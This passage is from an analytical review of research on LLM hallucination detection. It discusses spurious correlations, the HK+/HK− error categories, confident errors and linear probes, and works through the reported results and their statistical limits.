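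In the detailed runs, refusal also did not spread from one attribute to another. For example, a model trained to decline questions about unknown people's birthplaces would not learn to decline questions about their employers. This held even at ρ = 0, where unknown people should be easy to tell from known ones. Unlike the Gemma models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, Wang and colleagues' much smaller models either had no general signal for unknown names or did not learn to connect it to refusing.

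Wang and colleagues also tested a variant with a correlation based on style. Stronger correlations again reduced both correct answers about known people and refusals about unknown ones, so the effect is not limited to surnames.

### Real models and Wikipedia co-occurrence

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on the open web. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia, using SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Obeso and colleagues also used. They ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then extracted the entities in the question and in that answer, and calculated

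J = (articles that contain both) / (articles that contain either).

This ratio, the Jaccard similarity J, is 0 if the entities never share an article and 1 if they always do. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J and compared the results across groups.

Which tests they could run depended on their access to the model:

| Models | Detection tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | perplexity, two entropy measures, attention score and linear probes |
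| GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 | stated confidence and agreement between ten answers |

On the two open models, every detector got worse as J rose. Wang and colleagues report that most detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest J. The labels here are based on whether each answer is true, so this experiment is better evidence about false answers than the one with invented people.

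The top group also approximates a comparison that Cheang and colleagues did not report, between false and correct answers with similarly strong associations. If probes detected falsehood directly, they should have kept working in this group. The decline across groups is what one would expect if the lower groups contain mostly errors of ignorance, which probes detect well, and the top group contains more errors from strong associations. This explanation is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each answer depended on the subject.

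The evidence on GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 is weaker. Wang and colleagues used both through an API, which gave them no hidden states to test, although DeepSeek V3's weights are public. The results therefore don't show whether a probe could detect GPT-5's errors. As J rose, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave the same answer more often. Wang and colleagues interpret this as rising confidence even in wrong answers. But they describe the plotted values as averages over the models' responses, and correct answers may be more common in the groups with high J, which would justify some of the extra confidence.

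J is also a crude substitute for ρ. True answers usually share articles with the subject too, so a high J does not mean that an association is misleading. J also tends to be low for entities that appear in many articles. If a famous politician appears in 40,000 articles, a large city in 200,000, and both in 10,000, then J = 10,000/230,000, or about 0.04. For a minor poet in six articles and a village in five, with three in common, J = 3/8, or about 0.38. The second pair would fall into a much higher group, although a model has probably read far more about the first. The top group may therefore contain many specialized pairs and few associations like the one between Obama and Chicago.

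### Why a learner that generalizes is confident about strangers

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, using a learner much simpler than a language model. Each input x, which could represent a person, is a random point on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Its label y is +1 or −1.

They divide the sphere into correlation regions, which cover a share of about ρ, and a noisy region. The label is +1 for 99% of points in one half of the correlation regions and −1 for 99% of points in the other half. In the noisy region, the two labels are equally likely. Here ρ is the share of inputs with a strong correlation, whereas in the experiments it was the strength of the correlation.

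The best prediction for a new point is the average label of nearby points. This average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the positive half of the correlation regions, −0.98 in the negative half, and 0 in the noisy region, where memorizing individual points is the only way to get their labels right.

The learner is kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. Given N training points, the method chooses the function f that minimizes

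(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is large for functions that change abruptly, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for such changes.

The learner's confidence is the size of its output, |f(x)|. The detector flags an output as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ. Ideally, it would pass the training points, which represent known facts, and flag new points. The next table gives the confidence that Wang and colleagues' results imply for a very large training set.

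| Learner | Training point, correlation region | New point, correlation region | Training point, noisy region | New point, noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (λ above 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure memorization | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorizes and generalizes | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The smooth learner averages over neighbouring points, so it picks up the correlation but loses the individual labels in the noisy region, where the random labels cancel out. The detector fails in every region, accepting unfamiliar inputs in the correlation regions and flagging known facts in the noisy one.

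Pure memorization is the opposite case. If the kernel is so narrow that each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, a new point almost never has a neighbour close enough to matter, so its output is 0. A threshold of 0.5 then separates known from new perfectly. But the learner can predict nothing about new points, even where 99% of the labels agree. (The formula in Wang and colleagues' proof gives training points a confidence proportional to 1/(c + Nλ), where c is a constant. This falls to 0 as N grows if λ stays fixed, so the clean result needs λ to be 0 or to shrink quickly.)

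The main theorem concerns the third learner, which fits every training label exactly, including the noise, and still predicts new points almost as well as possible. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and Wang and colleagues consider it the closest match to a language model, which must both memorize facts and generalize. The learned function resembles a smooth curve with a very thin spike at each training point. The theorem covers two cases where benign overfitting can arise, one where the number of dimensions grows with the training set and one where the kernel combines an ordinary, broad part with a small, sharp one.

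For a new point in the correlation regions, this learner's confidence approaches 0.98 as N grows, so a detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will accept the point once N is large enough. The learner can generalize only if training points influence predictions for their neighbours, and that influence also makes it confident about neighbours that were not in the training set. Detection still works in the noisy region, where there is nothing to generalize, so the detector misses more unseen points as ρ increases.

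### What the theorem leaves open

The result requires distinct training points and a kernel that varies smoothly and depends only on the difference between two inputs. The ideal prediction must also be smooth enough for the kernel to represent, which is why Wang and colleagues leave thin gaps between the regions. They state the result for every new point in a region, but their proof bounds the average error over the sphere, so it supports the claim only for typical points.

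The theorem also covers only thresholds below 0.98. A learner that fits its training labels exactly has a confidence of 1 on those points and about 0.98 on new ones, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. In the theorem's limit, the detector's AUROC would approach 1. The gap in confidence comes from the 1% of labels that go against the correlation, and would vanish without them. Real networks are unlikely to be precise enough for this to help. When Wang and colleagues trained small networks on the same kind of data, the AUROC fell steadily as ρ rose.

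As in the experiments, a hallucination here means any output for an unseen input, even a correct one. In the correlation regions, 99% of the confident predictions that the detector misses would be correct. The theorem explains why a detector cannot use confidence to tell when the learner is guessing from a pattern, but not why a model would confidently prefer a false answer when the pattern only weakly favors it or when the model has stored the true one.

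Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to neural networks, including Transformers, using a known result that extremely wide networks, trained in a certain way with squared error, behave like kernel regression. Language models have finite width and learn to predict tokens with a different loss, so the extension to them is more an analogy than a proof.

The theorem's biggest limitation for hallucination probes is that it covers only confidence. Confidence is one number computed from the final hidden state, and a probe can read thousands of others. Two inputs can lead to equally confident outputs even if their hidden states differ, for example because one contains a trace of the model having seen that input before. The theorem doesn't rule out a probe that detects this trace. The case against probes depends on the experiments, where the probes deteriorated along with the confidence measures.

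### Strangers and famous people

Suppose a model gives Camden as the birthplace of an unknown person named Howell and Chicago as Obama's. In both cases, a strong statistical regularity produces a confident answer. The training data included nothing about this Howell, so the model contains no correct answer that could conflict with "Camden". But the data almost certainly included the fact that Obama was born in Honolulu, and that knowledge could leave a trace that a probe can detect.

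Attention blocking would probably class both errors as associated hallucinations. Guesses based on surnames seem to have been rare in Cheang and colleagues' data, perhaps partly because they left out citizenship and similar relations, the ones Wang and colleagues had in mind. Neither study measures how often such errors occur in everyday use.

Wang and colleagues also did not reproduce the error about Obama. Their detailed runs produced almost no wrong answers about known people, even at ρ = 0.9, where about one person in ten did not fit the pattern. After about 200 training exposures to a person, the surname did not override what the model had learned. However, the experiment gave every fact about a person equal exposure, whereas web text may repeat one fact about a famous person far more often than another.

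A different theory deals with that imbalance. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a model that has the relevant information but follows the wrong path to an answer, because another association was more frequent in pretraining. They treat each association as a latent "key" that a question can activate. Tong and colleagues use the same idea and write the odds between the right and wrong answers as proportional to

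(prior of right key / prior of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key / fit of question to wrong key).

The prior reflects how common an association was in the training data, and the fit reflects how strongly the question's wording is linked to it. In an invented example, the link between Obama and Chicago was ten times as common as the link between Obama and Honolulu, but "was born in" fits the Honolulu link five times as well. The odds of Honolulu against Chicago are then (1/10) × 5 = 1/2, so the model favours Chicago by two to one even though it has stored the right answer. If the wording fitted Honolulu 20 times as well, the odds would be two to one for Honolulu.

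The formula assumes that each key, once active, almost always leads to its own answer, that the rest of the prompt favours neither key, and that the model's preferences mirror the frequencies in its training data. Tong and colleagues provide some experimental support for the role of frequency. They shifted three models' preferences by giving them more exposure to one fact about an invented person than to another. Under this theory, an error about a famous person results from competition between two stored associations, and a detector might be able to pick up signs of the losing one.

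## Behavioural studies: errors made when the model can give the right answer

Hu and colleagues propose that a model gives a false answer because that answer is more familiar than the true one, which the model has also stored. If so, the model should give the true answer when someone asks the question differently. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by asking it the same question with several prompts.

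*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors into two kinds. In an HK− error, the model lacks the knowledge needed for the right answer. In an HK+ error, the model gives a wrong answer although it answers correctly under a similar prompt.

### The knowledge check and the change of prompt

Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions. To check knowledge, they gave each model three solved examples and had it answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers more than ordinary sampling does. A question counted as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong. They set aside the rest, about 3 to 5% of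 the total. About two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of those from Natural Questions counted as known.

They then asked the models the known questions again with extra text in the prompt. The table gives the share of these questions that each model now got wrong, as a range across the three models.

| Setting | Text added to the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
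| Truthful | an instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Persona | a request for help in the voice of an invented person | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Alice-Bob | a story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Snowballing | three other questions with false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Llama, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge check, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The instruction may not have caused the error, because the first three settings also include only one solved example instead of three, and that difference alone could change some answers.

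HK+ errors are a minority of all errors. With the truthful prompt, Llama made 842 of them on TriviaQA. It had failed another 7,356 questions in all six attempts, so HK+ errors were about 10% of the two groups combined. On Natural Questions, they were about 5%.

A model can give six right answers out of six even when the answer is not firmly known. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a single wrong answer 0.3, and each answer is one token long. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845. The greedy answer is right, and all five samples are right with a probability of 0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43. The check would therefore count nearly half of such questions as known, although a new prompt would need to shift the probabilities only slightly to produce the wrong answer.

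When Simhi and colleagues added another instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models corrected between 9 and 51% of their HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and setting, but only about 1 to 3% of their HK− errors. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since the models had already answered every HK+ question correctly under a different prompt.

In *HACK*, a follow-up with the same three models, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a test that doesn't rely on wording. They averaged the models' internal states for correct answers and for errors, then added the difference between the averages to 48 attention heads while the model answered. They added the same vector for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them, and a corrected answer has to draw on what the model has stored. On TriviaQA this fixed 13 to 21% of HK+ errors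 and 5 to 7% of HK− errors. The HK− corrections suggest that the models sometimes had the right answer even after six failures.

### Errors made with confidence

A measure of uncertainty would catch HK+ errors if the model always wavered when making them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes confidently even though it knows the right answer, which they call CHOKE (certain hallucinations overriding known evidence). Their knowledge check was nearly the same as before. To induce errors, they used the Alice-Bob story and a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They tested the three earlier models, the instruction-tuned version of each (trained further to follow instructions) and the larger Gemma-2-27B.

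They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated HK+ errors from correct answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10 and 40% of HK+ errors were classed as certain. Instruction tuning increased certainty in the errors. With the child prompt, about 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma was no less certain in its errors than the smaller one.

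Confident errors also recur across prompts. Of those Llama made on TriviaQA under either prompt, 27% appeared under both, compared with 4% for random subsets of the same size drawn from its HK+ errors. An equally large subset of its least confident HK+ errors overlapped by 18%, so repetition isn't unique to confident errors.

Some of the confident errors are probably correct answers that were marked wrong. Simhi and colleagues list one example from each of six models. In one, Mistral-Instruct wrongly names J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with a probability of 0.99, although it had earlier named Scholastic. But another model gives "species richness" as the term for the number of different species in an area, which is the standard term, and is marked wrong because the dataset's answer was "biodiversity". A third gives Molly Parker as the actress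 who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the dataset's answer was June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series. Two doubtful labels out of six don't give a reliable rate, and a manual check of 40 supposed hallucinations in *HACK* found only one that was essentially correct. Still, mislabelled answers are likely to be concentrated among the confident ones, and a detector would be right not to flag them.

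*HACK* combines the two distinctions into four categories:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (HK+) | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| Does not know it (HK−) | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

Certainty misalignment is the same thing as CHOKE. To answer the objection that odd prompts cause these errors, Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 ordinary prompts, such as plain requests for help and prompts that follow common prompting advice. Human annotators rated them as more neutral than prompts written to manipulate a model. On ten of these prompts, the models still answered 4 to 5% of known TriviaQA questions and 7 to 11% of known Natural Questions incorrectly. Across all 56, errors made with certainty averaged between 9 and 43% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

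### How well probes separate these errors from correct answers

Cheang and colleagues' account suggests that probes should have trouble detecting errors that draw on stored knowledge. HK+ errors seem a natural test of this. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the answer, using 70% of a dataset with up to 1,000 examples each of correct answers, HK+ errors and HK− errors.

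When the probe sorted examples into all three groups, its accuracy at the highest layer was 60 to 70% in the snowballing setting and about 50% in the others, compared with 33% for guessing. These results do not necessarily show that the probe can tell HK+ errors from correct answers. A probe that recognised every HK− error and guessed between the other two groups would be right on all of the first third of the examples and half of the remaining two thirds, for an accuracy of 67%. Separating the two kinds of error from each other was easier, with a best accuracy close to 80% in the snowballing setting.

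In the direct comparison, which excludes HK− errors, probes separated HK+ errors from correct answers substantially better than chance for all three models. Simhi and colleagues plot these accuracies by layer but don't list the values. Both groups came from the same prompt setting, so the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting a changed prompt. Probes trained on snowballing errors also worked on Alice-Bob errors, with an average loss of about five percentage points at layer 15. For transfer between the milder settings in *HACK*, the loss was less than 5%.

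Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained on the model's own answers always did better on HK+ errors than probes trained on a generic set, in which the model was given a question followed by either the true answer or a plausible false one that Mistral had written. One reason for the difference may be that models make these errors on different questions. Llama, Gemma and Mistral knew many of the same answers (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA) but shared few HK+ errors on the questions they all knew (similarities between 0.1 and 0.36). Lee and colleagues similarly found that a direction computed from supplied answers was useless on Qwen's own answers.

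Simhi and colleagues report that probes trained at the last token of the question predicted HK+ errors well, before the model had written anything. Probes trained at the end of the model's own answers transferred unevenly to this position, scoring 60 to 70% in some layers on TriviaQA but low on Natural Questions. Probes trained on the generic set scored at or below chance. Cheang and colleagues' main detector reads the same position, so this is where the two lines of work overlap most.

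However, the early detection results come from the snowballing setting, where the prompt contains three false answers. A model might continue that pattern, and its hidden state could then reflect something like "answer wrongly here". That would be easy to detect but would have little to do with a misleading association. It could explain part of the signal, but is unlikely to explain all of it, given the transfer to milder settings.

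Confident errors are a harder test because a probe can't find them by detecting hesitation. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured what share of confident HK+ errors each method caught on Natural Questions, averaged over six models. Uncertainty-based methods did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on confident ones. A linear probe at layer 15 did nearly as well on confident errors as on HK+ errors overall. Raising the share of confident errors in its training data to 65% improved it further, and they report that it beat existing methods by 1 to 5%.

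This counts against a strict version of the limit, in which hidden states contain nothing that distinguishes a confident error from a correct answer when the model has the relevant knowledge. It is harder to say how strongly, because certainty can still vary above the threshold, and the probe may detect that the model's knowledge of these answers is slightly weaker than its knowledge of the ones it gets right.

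### Known facts that the model fails to use

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but Hu and colleagues found that much larger models also make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. They used ScientistQA, the set of two-candidate questions that Tong and colleagues also used. To build it, Hu and colleagues searched Wikipedia-based profiles for pairs of very similar scientists. Google's Gemini model then wrote a description that fits both people, plus one fact that rules out exactly one of them. The set has 2,925 questions, and the tested model is given only the description and the two names.

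Each question comes with two knowledge checks on the decisive fact, one about the wrong candidate and one about the right one. In a setting with little written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist on 699 questions (23.9%). It answered both checks correctly for 60.66% of those errors, and both incorrectly for 1.3%.

Claude passed both checks on 60.66% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 76% of all questions. Its error rate was 19% when it passed both and 40% when it didn't, so knowing the facts helped a good deal but did not always prevent errors. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of errors with both checks correct ranged from 36 to 80%. Gemini had the highest shares, but it made few errors and had helped to write the questions. Checks on a single stated fact are probably also easier to pass by luck than six open questions in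 a row.

More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2%. Putting both profiles in the prompt also reduced errors, to five in the low-reasoning setting and none in the setting with more reasoning. The errors therefore come mostly from failing to use the decisive fact. Claude erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two (17%, against 34% otherwise), so a general preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that the cause is associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, but they had no access to the models' training data and could not measure how common such associations are.

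They also ran standard detectors on the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions whose facts the model knew, three detectors that read internal states had AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73, while the label-free uncertainty methods reached at most 0.59. These scores are close to those for associated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' tests, though the task is quite different. The best of the three, modelled on Aiersilan's method, did better on these questions than on the full set, where it scored 0.65. The other two scored about the same on both.

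### Errors that rewording cures

Kim and colleagues start with questions the model gets wrong in their original form. They define semantic illusions as errors that some rewording or change of settings corrects, and confabulations as confident errors that persist. Labels based on about ten rewordings per question mostly agreed with those based on the full set of 30 (Cohen's κ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

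A semantic illusion requires much less knowledge than an HK+ error. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. Luck may produce some of these cases. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time would get at least one right answer in 30 independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45. The true probability should be lower, because a model tends to repeat its guesses, so the tries aren't independent. Kim and colleagues also point out that a confabulation could become a semantic illusion if someone found the right wording, so their count of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that prompts cannot elicit.

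Of the re-evaluated methods, mitigation worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained the hardest errors to fix even with outside knowledge. Detectors also performed worst on confabulations. Signals based on the meaning of the answers were the most useful for detecting semantic illusions, but not for detecting confabulations. One explanation is that a model with access to both answers sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, so the conflict appears in its text.

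### Two different questions about the same error

None of these categories corresponds to associated or unassociated hallucinations, because the studies measured different properties. Cheang and colleagues measured whether the false answer depends on the subject, while Simhi's and Kim's groups tested whether the model can also produce the true answer. An error can have either property, both, or neither.

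| | The model can also give the true answer | The model cannot give the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The false answer depends strongly on the subject** | It says that Obama was born in Chicago, but answers "Honolulu" when someone rewords the question. | It has read the wrong name for a politician's father many times and the right one never, so it always gives the wrong name. |
| **The false answer depends weakly on the subject** | It knows that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but under another prompt it answers "Pacific Ocean", where most ocean trenches are. | It says that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and knows nothing about her. |

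The Java Trench answers are real outputs from Mistral in the truthful setting, but their place in the table is a guess because nobody blocked the model's attention to the word "Java" to see whether it would still say "Pacific Ocean". The other three examples are invented. Filling the table with measured cases would require running the attention test and a knowledge check on the same errors, and none of these studies did both.

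The table also shows that HK− combines errors about people absent from the model's training data with errors about people about whom it has learned something false. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that an uninformed guess may come from memorised misinformation or from confident invention. A probe for missing knowledge should detect the Portland error and miss the one about the politician's father, but a knowledge check labels both HK−.

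The difference between the two cells in the top row may be the important one for detection. When the model has stored both Chicago and Honolulu, the answer it doesn't give could leave a trace even if it gives the other with high probability, and a probe could learn to recognise that kind of conflict across many subjects. A model that has learned only the false name of the father has no competing answer to leave such a trace.

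The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that models make confident errors on questions they can answer, and that probes can distinguish these errors from correct answers better than chance, sometimes before the answer begins. The claim that a conflict between two stored answers produces the signal is an inference. Weaker knowledge would produce a similar signal. To rule that out, researchers would have to match HK+ errors with correct answers that the model gives just as firmly under both prompts.

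No study described here isolates learned falsehoods, so the claim about them is entirely an inference. It also has an exception, because a model that has learned the wrong name for someone's father may also have learned facts that contradict it, for example that the named man was born after his supposed child. The model's weights would then contain evidence against the answer, but a probe could use that evidence only if the model retrieved it while answering.

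## Tests for a correctness signal beyond recall

If a model that writes "Chicago" has also stored "Honolulu", its hidden states might still contain a signal that Honolulu is the right city. The best evidence for such a signal comes from probes that read the answer itself, especially in experiments that compare several answers to the same question.

### Reading the answer instead of the question

Orgad and colleagues found an advantage for exact answer tokens on TriviaQA with Mistral, and it also appeared with Llama and on other tasks. The last column gives the best score based on the model's output, either its token probabilities or its own estimate of how likely the answer is to be true.

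| Model and task | Probe, end of question | Probe, exact answer | Best output-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Cheang and colleagues' main detector uses hidden states from the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues found that probing the answer instead raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.06 for Llama and 0.09 for Mistral, so Cheang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.69 may underestimate how well a probe can detect associated hallucinations. But Orgad and colleagues pooled all errors, and the gain could come mostly from errors of ignorance.

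Winobias is more informative. It tests whether a model links a pronoun to an occupation by gender stereotype rather than by the sentence's meaning. Many of the errors probably come from a strong learned association, and the low output-based scores suggest that models make them confidently. A probe can evidently detect many such errors. However, the sentence contains the right answer, so the model does not need to recall it. The sentences also follow a few patterns, and a probe could learn which ones the model gets wrong. That may be why the probe reaches 0.80 or more before the answer begins.

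### Errors that a model repeats

A strong association should make a model give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For each pattern, they trained a probe to distinguish it from the others using the hidden states from the greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models.

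| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| It is right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| It gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| It gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Repeated errors are this study's closest equivalent to associated hallucinations, and their scores of 0.59 to 0.67 look similar to Cheang and colleagues' 0.63 to 0.69. The scattered answers, which suggest ignorance, are easy to recognise. This pattern seems to support the recall reading.

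The figures measure different things, though. Cheang and colleagues' detector had to separate associated hallucinations from correct answers, while this probe had to separate repeated errors from correct answers, refusals and scattered guesses. A linear probe is bad at picking out a group that lies between others. Suppose that one direction in the hidden states gives correct answers a value of 3, repeated errors 2 and scattered guesses 1. With equal numbers of correct answers and guesses, a probe for repeated errors that uses this direction has an AUROC of 0.5, because the repeated errors score above all the guesses but below all the correct answers. The same direction still separates repeated errors from correct answers perfectly. The low scores are therefore compatible with a strong signal of correctness. Orgad and colleagues don't report how well a probe separates repeated errors from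 correct answers alone, which would reveal such a signal.

A model may also repeat an error that does not depend on the subject. For example, it might name the same common city for every obscure person, and that answer would be consistent without being an associated hallucination.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question, taking the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA, Winobias and the mathematics set. On TriviaQA, the gain was minimal for questions the model already mostly answered correctly, but it reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. These included questions on which the model mostly repeated one error but gave the right answer at least once.

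Part of that gain follows from how they formed the groups. If a model gives one wrong answer 20 times, other wrong answers seven times and the right answer three times, choosing the most frequent answer is always wrong, while a random choice is right 10% of the time. Any rule that departs from the majority will look good on such questions, so random choice is the fairer comparison. (One of the groups with large gains carries the label for questions on which the model never gave the right answer. That must be a slip, since no method could have found a right answer there.)

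Still, an improvement of 30 points or more is hard to explain by chance alone. It suggests that some hidden states favour an answer the model rarely gives. However, the method works only if the right answer appears among the samples, so it fails when an association is strong enough to exclude that answer altogether.

### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure of knowledge. For a question q and a method of scoring answers, they pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculate

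K(q) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A K of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Scores based on the model's token probabilities measure what Gekhman and colleagues call external knowledge, and scores based on its hidden states measure internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

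"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers to each question were one greedy answer, 1,000 sampled answers, and the reference answer if it was not already among them. Another language model marked each candidate as correct or incorrect. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer.

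One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six candidates were as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | Self-check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
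| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Generation probability ranks three of them correctly (K = 0.375), the self-check five (0.625) and the probe all eight. "BMW" looks like an associated hallucination, since the engine's name probably leads Gemma to give it a high probability, but the probe ranks it near the bottom. Gekhman and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration and did not measure how much the answer depended on the name "B58".

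The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap over the best external score averaged 40% (0.70 versus 0.50, for example). It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

The added reference answers make generation probability look worse. They were missing from the samples for 64% of the questions because the model hardly ever gives them, so generation probability is almost certain to rank them low. The self-check does not have this disadvantage and was the best external score in every case, so the added answers do not fully explain the gap.

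For 9% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, yet the probe ranked the added reference answer above all of them. The model was given this answer and had not generated it, so the result shows that it can distinguish a correct answer from wrong ones, which is easier than producing one.

All candidates for a question share the same subject, so the model's familiarity with that subject cannot explain why a probe ranks one above another. This is the strongest objection to the view that probes detect only whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. It does not quite establish that probes detect truth, because a probe could also rank candidates by how strongly the model links each one to the subject. That would usually put the right answer first, but it would favour Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

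Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the greedy answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. In an associated hallucination, the model instead prefers the wrong answer. Ranking answers well in such cases would require the probe to generalize, but the average K does not show how often it did so.

Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy was 21.2% with greedy decoding, 22.0% with the most frequent answer, and 23.7% with the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so in nearly half of those cases the probe scored a wrong answer highest. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point. It is evidently much easier to rank a right answer above most of the wrong ones than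 above all of them.

Gekhman and colleagues do not separate wrong candidates that depend strongly on the subject from other wrong candidates, so their results do not settle the dispute over associated hallucinations. Their questions about spouses overlap with one of the four relations that Cheang and colleagues use, so researchers could apply the attention-blocking test to the same answers.

### Where the signal at the answer comes from

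Blocking attention to a question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", flips a probe's prediction for some answers but not for others. Blocking randomly chosen words had little effect. Luo and colleagues call the answers whose predictions flip "question-anchored" and the others "answer-anchored". The question-anchored answers were more accurate and tended to concern better-known subjects.

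Another test used only correct answers and replaced the question's subject with one from a different question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored answers. For those answers, the probe seems to respond to whether the question and answer match, which is closer to correctness than familiarity is.

A classifier could also tell the two groups apart from the model's ordinary hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 for the three models in the main results. Luo and colleagues used this classifier to combine two specialised probes:

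p = π · p(Q) + (1 − π) · p(A),

where p(Q) and p(A) are the predictions of probes trained on question-anchored and answer-anchored examples, and π is the estimated probability that the answer is question-anchored. They also tried reweighting, which strengthens or weakens the answer's attention to the question before a probe reads it. The results for Llama-3-8B were typical.

| Dataset | Single probe | Mixture of probes | Reweighting |
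|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.887 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| HotpotQA | 0.822 | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.791 |

The mixture's gains of 0.03 to 0.04 are useful, but they are not strong evidence for two separate mechanisms. A mixture of linear probes can fit a more complicated boundary than a single probe, which could help even if there were only one mechanism.

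The grouping may have a simpler explanation. Blocking the key words may make the probe label every answer false, because it removes the information that supported a "true" label. Only answers first labeled true would then flip and be grouped as question-anchored. If the probe first labeled 50 of 100 answers true and 50 false, and was right about 40 in each set, 80% of the question-anchored answers would be correct, compared with 20% of the answer-anchored ones. This would reproduce the observed link between grouping and accuracy, and probably the one with popularity, without two mechanisms. Counting the flips in each direction separately would test this explanation.

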